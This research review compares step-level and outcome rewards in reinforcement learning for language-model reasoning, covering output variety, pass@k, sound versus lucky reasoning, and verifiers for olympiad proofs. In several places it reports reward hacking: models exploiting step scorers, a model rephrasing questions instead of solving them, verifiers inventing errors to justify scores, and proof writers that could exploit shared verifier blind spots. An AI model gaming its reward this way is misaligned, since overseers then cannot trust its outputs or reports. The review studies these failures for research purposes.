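| GRPO with the usual penalty | 30.6%, 50.9% | 48.7%, 68.3% | 45.7%, 61.8% |
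| FRPO | 30.7%, 52.2% | 46.5%, 66.6% | 53.6%, 72.6% |

FRPO clearly did best with the 30B model, where it also ended with higher entropy and stayed closer to the base model. With the 4B model, the usual penalty did better on both measures. At both sizes, the methods rank the same on pass@16 as on accuracy, so better answers overall could explain much of the difference. The 1.7B runs are more informative about variety because their average accuracies are almost equal, and in those runs FRPO's pass@16 was 2.7 points higher than that of GRPO without a penalty. The paper's standard deviations come from resampling answers, not from repeating the training.

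These results provide little evidence about process reward models (PRMs), because FRPO doesn't assess whether a step is good. They support the older idea that a KL penalty can preserve variety, and suggest that its effect depends on how it is applied. Training collapsed at all three sizes when the team added the penalty to the reward before GRPO's normalisation.

### Comparisons with more attempts

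The strongest evidence that step rewards preserve a model's range comes from Setlur and colleagues, who trained a 2B Gemma model with either outcome rewards or rewards for progress under a prover. In tests of pass@k with up to 128 attempts, the model trained with progress rewards was more than 7% ahead at every $k$, and its pass@k rose faster as $k$ grew. From 64 attempts onwards, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning.

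The lead grew with $k$ here, which is good evidence that the models differ in the range of problems they can solve. A model that is only more accurate usually loses some of its lead as $k$ grows, because the other model catches up on problems that both can solve. Setlur and colleagues think progress rewards encourage exploration by reinforcing useful steps even in failed attempts, whereas outcome rewards discourage every step of a failure. They saw the same pattern in their artificial task with a hidden run of tokens, where after 100 iterations pass@k grew five times as fast with progress rewards as with outcome rewards.

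The differences were smaller in other comparisons. In the Lean theorem-proving experiment, step credit raised pass@64 only slightly more than ordinary GRPO did, and Gao and colleagues' repaired step scores hardly changed pass@16.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured variety more directly in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 points. The model first learned from ten random paths for each pair of points in the training set, so they knew which solutions it had seen. They then counted the different correct paths the model produced in 100 samples per pair.

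With an outcome reward and no KL penalty, the policy gradient reached 100% training accuracy, but the number of different paths kept falling until only one remained per pair. Training beyond that point also lowered accuracy on new pairs. A KL penalty preserved more paths but limited training accuracy. The paper proves that variety declines on average even when every path is correct, because of the same kind of drift as in the two-style example. The proof assumes a reward of 1 for each correct path and no baseline. Under GRPO, a group with only correct answers has zero advantages, so this drift would stop at perfect accuracy.

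Step rewards preserved variety in this experiment only with a different algorithm. Wang and colleagues used Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the future reward of each move. A move's reward rose by 1 if it reached the target and fell by 1 if it joined two unconnected points. All useful moves then approach the same predicted value, so the model does not favor one over another. When Q-learning used only an outcome reward, accuracy ended near zero.

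The team did not test a policy gradient with step rewards, so the reward, the algorithm, or both could explain the variety. This matters because language-model training nearly always uses a policy gradient. When two moves receive equal step scores, a policy gradient does not restore one that has become rare, whereas Q-learning moves their predicted values back toward each other.

### What entropy and small k can miss

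Average entropy is a poor measure of variety in style. Suppose a response has 300 tokens and one of them decides between two styles. An even split adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the response's total entropy, an average of 0.0023 per token. The gap in the data-analysis experiment was 0.06 per token, about 26 times as much as the choice of style could contribute. A model could lose one style completely and still have the higher average if its wording or variable names varied slightly more.

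Training runs can differ in entropy while having similar success rates. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) compared its method for controlling entropy with GRPO on a 7B Qwen mathematics model. After two epochs, entropy was 0.418 with SCOPE-RL and 0.151 with GRPO, but the shares of training problems on which all, some or none of the attempts were right differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. By the fourth epoch, every attempt failed on 31.8% of problems with SCOPE-RL and 39.8% with GRPO. The higher entropy may have helped later, but after two epochs it was not a sign that the model could solve a wider range of problems.

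Higher entropy can also accompany worse results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reversing the direction of the KL divergence gave worse results with the 1.7B model, and the team suspects that the reversal kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. High entropy also doesn't require step scores. With the pass@k reward of Chen and colleagues, entropy rose from training step 200 onwards.

Whether entropy rises or falls depends on which tokens training reinforces. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each step its own advantage and reports sustained entropy and 12.9% better test accuracy than GRPO. According to the paper, entropy falls when training reinforces choices that are already probable and rises when it reinforces rare ones. For a choice between two tokens, moving the more probable one from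 90% to 95% lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, while moving the rarer one from 10% to 20% raises it from 0.33 to 0.50. Step scores therefore help preserve entropy only if they often favour the rarer choice.

Pass@3 has a different weakness. Consider two models on a set of problems, half of them easy and half hard:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Pass@3 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% per attempt | 1% per attempt | 48.3% | 96% |
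| Model B | 70% per attempt | 0% per attempt | 48.7% | 50% |

Model B looks slightly better at three attempts, although it cannot solve half of the problems that model A can eventually solve. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives $k = 512$ as an example of where trained models fall below their base models. In the FRPO experiments, every successfully trained model was still ahead of its base model at $k = 16$, even without a KL penalty, so 16 attempts may have been too few to reveal a loss.

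Step scores can also narrow the range of styles without lowering entropy. Suppose styles A and B are equally accurate, but a scorer gives A's steps 0.9 on average and B's 0.8. If the average step score makes up half of the reward, A's reward is 0.05 higher. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^5$, or about 148, though entropy within style A need not fall. The outcome reward alone would have left the odds unchanged.

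Models trained on step rewards have sometimes taken whatever the scorer rates highly to an extreme. Cheng and colleagues saw one model learn to write only planning steps and another put everything into a single step. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of progress, the model ended up rephrasing the question instead of solving it. Step rewards clearly reduced variety in these cases, but neither team reported pass@k at large $k$ for those runs.

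### Whether the runs were comparable

Entropy usually falls as training raises accuracy, so at a fixed training step, one method can look more varied than another only because it has made less progress. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) addresses this by plotting reward against entropy throughout training, then comparing entropy at equal reward and reward at equal entropy. Its adaptive sampling method did better than GRPO on both comparisons with a 1.5B model. Nobody seems to have compared step and outcome rewards this way.

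In each existing comparison, the runs differed in something besides the reward. Qiu and colleagues compared entropy after the same number of training steps, and their training formula has no KL penalty under either reward, but the final accuracies differed. Accuracy also differed in Setlur and colleagues' runs, and their verifiers were trained on millions of additional completions. The 1.7B runs with FRPO matched in accuracy, but their KL penalties differed by design. Accuracy nearly matched in Gao and colleagues' runs, where the repaired step scores raised it by less than two points, and they found almost no difference in pass@16.

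Few teams repeated their training runs. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three times with each reward, but they tested the models by always choosing the most probable token, which gives one answer per problem and no measure of variety. Some of their results also come from the last model saved before reward hacking began, so those results exclude any loss of variety that came with the hacking.

The evidence suggests that some step rewards can keep outputs varied, especially when they measure progress under a model other than the one being trained. It does not support a general rule that scoring steps makes outputs more varied.

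### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tracked how styles learned in pretraining change under step rewards in a model whose pretraining data are known. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they counted paths through a network rather than styles from different datasets. The models in *Echo Chamber* would be a good starting point for such a study, because the format of each output shows which dataset it resembles.

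Researchers could pretrain 150M-parameter models on general mathematical text and code, together with TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 and OpenMathInstruct2. Three mixtures of this data would cover the main cases. The most accurate style would be the most common in the first and a minority in the second. The third would reuse the earlier mixture with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, where the model settled on a less accurate style, to test whether step rewards prevent that.

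Each model would then go through the same reinforcement learning algorithm with six different rewards or forms of credit:

| Training signal | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong final answer | The usual takeover by one style |
| The same reward, with step credit from the model's own completions | Better credit without outside information |
| Outcome plus progress under a prover that knows all the styles | Outside information about useful steps |
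| Outcome plus progress under a prover that knows only prose | The effect of a scorer's preferences |
| Outcome plus the average of the same step scores as in the third row | A whole-response score without step credit |
| Pass@k | Reshaping without step scores |

Running each combination five times, with KL weights of 0.001 and 0.01, would take 180 runs in total. The most informative runs would need to be repeated with 1B models, because the larger model in *Echo Chamber* tended to write in a different style from the smaller one.

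The main measurement would be the share of each style throughout training. If the shares are $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the effective number of styles is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\right)$$

Three styles that make up 62%, 28% and 10% of outputs amount to about 2.4 effective styles, while shares of 98%, 1% and 1% amount to about 1.1. Researchers would also measure token entropy separately within each style, and pass@k for k up to at least 256. They would compare runs both at equal accuracy and after equal numbers of rollouts.

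Researchers should also test each solution style by supplying its opening words and letting the model continue. A model that still solves problems this way has kept the ability and only stopped using the style unprompted. Ordinary pass@k cannot distinguish this from losing the ability, because in both cases the style almost never appears in the samples.

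## Do step rewards change how a model reasons?

Accuracy gains such as PURE's don't show whether a model reasons better, because two models can give equally many right answers, in equally varied ways, and still differ in how often their reasoning is sound. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to compare in detail how often models trained with each kind of feedback reason soundly.

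### Right answers with faulty steps

DeepMind researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the word problems in GSM8K. In the outcome-based version, the model was shown five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and learned to imitate those that ended with the correct number. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate human-written solutions. Some versions then continued training on solutions that scored well with an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM).

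In tests, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions from each model, all of which had the right answer.

| What the model learned from | How the team picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
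| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM step scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two basic versions were almost equally accurate, but the outcome-based version reached correct answers through faulty steps much more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still got the right total for two days.

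This comparison is between imitating human solutions and training on right answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of step scores. The last two rows come closer, because both versions started from the same fine-tuned model. The PRM version chose each step by that step's own score, much as MONA later did. The two versions had almost the same rate of faulty reasoning. The ratings are also noisy. The 19.8% in the first row is the average of 7.9%, the rate if both raters had to find an error, and 31.7%, the rate if one was enough.

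The ORM did so well because it had learned something close to step checking. Its training labels recorded only whether each solution ended in the right answer, yet its judgements agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels only 77% of the time. Part of this gap arises because nobody can tell from a correct opening that a mistake will follow. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at last steps. They think recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer.

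They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. If an assistant could raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users, an ORM trained on those ratings could learn to score manipulation highly.

### Step rewards for a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) ran a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. The step reward was the share of a response's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Mixed rewards gave this share a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and gave the remaining weight to the final answer. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems but judged the reasoning on only 45 of them.

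| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.13% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 steps, 0.9 outcome | 49.30% | – | – |
| 0.5 steps, 0.5 outcome | 57.40% | – | – |
| 0.9 steps, 0.1 outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Step rewards alone gave the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract says they improve reasoning traces. The step-trained model wrote long solutions, which differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-trained model. These long solutions often contradicted themselves. Giving the outcome a small weight seems to have prevented this, while giving step rewards a small weight did worse than leaving them out.

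On 45 questions, the valid shares of 0.22, 0.40 and 0.60 are 10, 18 and 27 solutions. The gap between 10 and 27 is too large to be sampling noise, but the gap between 10 and 18 could be. The team also trained only once with each reward, so another run might change the order. Oddly, the model trained to match reference steps matched fewer of them on these questions than the outcome-trained model did.

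A simpler explanation for the accuracy gain than better reasoning is that the step-trained model had more information to learn from. The reference solutions contain every intermediate number, while the outcome reward uses only the final one. A valid solution can also fail to match the reference. In the problem about pens, the reference might be 19 − 4 = 15, 15 / 3 = 5 and 5 × 5 = 25. A model that multiplies first writes 15 × 5 = 75 and then 75 / 3 = 25, which is just as valid, but 75 doesn't appear in the reference. And since the whole response gets a single reward, every token still gets the same advantage.

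### Whether outcome rewards improve reasoning by themselves

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards already favour sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly with probability $p$. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $a$, and flawed reasoning with probability $b$. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are then

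$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as $a$ is greater than $b$, training makes sound reasoning more likely on average. With $p = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, sound reasoning gets +1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36.

These averages don't show the flawed solutions that happen to end in the right answer. They make up 8% of all responses in this example, and each gets an advantage of +1.69, the same as a sound solution with the right answer. Sound solutions with right answers make up 18%, so 31% of the right answers come from flawed reasoning. At the optimum with a KL penalty, responses with right answers keep their odds relative to each other, so the model could be right almost every time and still reach 31% of its answers through flawed reasoning.

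*FAPO* (2025) reports a similar result from actual training, where accuracy rose steadily but the rate of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. But in the training run that Wen and colleagues examined, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the beginning, possibly because sound methods, unlike lucky mistakes, carry over to other problems. Many right answers to the easier training questions still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps.

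The assumption that $a$ exceeds $b$ can also fail, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has memorised an answer may do better by jumping to it than by attempting a derivation that could go wrong. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied solutions in which the right result appears without a valid derivation. They asked the model for only the answers to the same problems and looked at its 64 most probable guesses. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. They take this as a sign of memorisation, which an outcome reward would reinforce.

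### Measuring sound reasoning with CoT-pass@k

Wen and colleagues also proposed a measurement called CoT-pass@k, named for the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. It works like pass@k, but a response counts only if its answer is right and a judge approves its reasoning. The judge was an 8B DeepSeek model that checked each solution several times.

They used CoT-pass@k to re-examine the finding that base models overtake their trained versions at large $k$. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its DAPO-trained version in ordinary pass@k, but in CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed clearly ahead up to $k = 1{,}024$. The effect was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The AIME result suggests that many of the base model's late successes were lucky. That interpretation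 fits poorly with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found valid derivations for most of the hard problems their base models had solved.

This measurement is only reliable if the judge assesses reasoning accurately. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the original judge and two larger ones on 720 correct solutions and on damaged copies of them. The table shows how often each judge approved the reasoning.

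| Change to the solution | Original judge | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| Wrong final answer | 71% | 18% | 34% |
| Same wrong answer throughout the solution | 62% | 25% | 54% |

A wrong number in the middle of the reasoning did not measurably change any judge's verdicts. The larger judges rejected most wrong final answers, but accepted them more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. They seem to check mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agree. CoT-pass@k also adds little to pass@k on newer models. The average gap between the two at $k = 64$ was 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for more recent ones.

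This weakens Wen and colleagues' case but doesn't refute it. A single altered number in a long solution can look like a typo, and the judges may still notice cruder faults. Qwen3.6 rejected more than a third of the Qwen2.5 models' solutions with correct answers, so it was reacting to something in them. Wen and colleagues also read many of the base model's solutions and found flawed reasoning. Their results are fair evidence that outcome training leads to more coherent solutions, and weaker evidence that the solutions are valid. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) similarly found that outcome rewards made GSM8K reasoning more coherent, but did not find that this coherence amounted to validity.

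### Whether the model uses its reasoning

Reasoning can be valid on paper and have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning off after each token and making the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its original answer after $k$ of $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

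$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token on, the sum is zero and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first half of the text and then jumps to 0.9, the score is about 0.27 bits.

The team also measured sufficiency, meaning whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On puzzles where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so better reasoning could earn little extra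 reward there.

Adding the two measurements to the reward raised both without changing accuracy. This is a form of reward shaping that scores no individual step. A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning also helped. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that outcome training changed the probabilities of a model's final outputs but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

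### Rewarding the quality of a whole solution

A training method can try to remove solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to judge right answers from a 7B Qwen mathematics model and found flawed reasoning in 26% of them. Its method uses a PRM to discard the worse half of the right answers before each update, which removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the PRM helped only moderately. The flawed share would fall from 26% to about 18%.

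Mang and colleagues instead changed the reward. Their reward model grades each complete solution against criteria written for that problem and penalises unjustified jumps. Compared with an outcome reward on a 4B Qwen model, it made sudden jumps to the right answer 71% rarer. On the 2024 AIME, the model found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% after outcome training.

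The model trained with graded solutions also had a higher ordinary pass@1024, about 84% compared with 58% for the outcome-trained model, so part of the gain came from solving more problems. But it had a sound solution for about three quarters of the problems it solved, while the outcome-trained model had one for less than half. This is good evidence that a reward can change how a model reasons as well as how often it is right. The grade applies to the whole solution, so the improvement did not depend on giving each step its own credit.

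### Training a verifier for proofs

A reward for a proof has to depend on the argument itself, because there is no final number to check. Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so step rewards can't make accepted proofs any sounder. They can only help a model find more proofs, and it's uncertain whether they do. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, one model's pass@64 on the ProofNet benchmark stayed at about 19% after training with step credit.

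Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. For these, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model as a verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and then gives a score:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a sound argument with small errors or missing details;
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap.

Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier earned $1 - |s' - s|$ for predicting a score of $s'$ when the experts had given $s$. This left a loophole. A verifier could give a flawed proof the right score and justify it with an error that wasn't there. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product

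$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so a correct score with an invented reason can earn nothing. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate.

The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. If the verifier gives its proof a score of $s$ and the model's own assessment gives $s'$, it earns

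$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \Big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}\Big)$$

The table shows the reward when the format is correct and, where the model's score is accurate, the meta-verifier fully approves its assessment.

| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error pays better than hiding it, and repairing it pays better still.

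As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and an old verifier would miss more of them. DeepSeek therefore had the verifier review and score each new proof many times, and had the meta-verifier check every problem the reviews reported. A proof is labeled with the lowest score it received if the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reviews that gave that score. It is labeled 1 if the meta-verifier confirms no reported problem. Experts label the remaining proofs, or the team discards them. In the last two rounds, the automatic labels completely replaced human ones.

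The final model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs. These results also depended on a large search, in which the model began with 64 proofs per problem and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The paper includes no matching run with a different reward, so the size of the verifier's contribution is unknown. The results still show that a learned reward for reasoning can work on a large scale, less than a year after DeepSeek rejected such rewards for R1.

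Like the grades used by Mang and colleagues, the verifier's score is a single number for the whole proof, so the reward can depend on every step of the argument without assigning credit to any particular one. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model with a similar grader, calls its method outcome-reward training.

### What later proof systems found

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, first trained a 30B model with outcome rewards, then used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade its full solutions. With additional search, the model scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems, enough for gold. The team considered the proof grader easier to fool than an answer checker, so it replaced badly formatted or highly repetitive responses with a fixed fallback before grading.

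In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra with DeepSeek's reward but left out the part for self-assessment. Their system officially entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold. It combined the trained model with two other versions, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

These systems make their verifiers stricter by repeating the check. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. If a single check misses a certain flaw 60% of the time, eight independent checks would all miss it less than 2% of the time. Repeating the check also rejects more good proofs. If each check had a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proof, all eight would approve only 78% of good proofs.

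However, the checks are not fully independent. At the 2026 IMO, Nemotron's own verifier and a separate panel of models both gave the system about 32 points, while the official score was 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both gave too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. More checks by the same models would not remove it, and a proof writer trained on their scores could learn to make the mistakes they miss.
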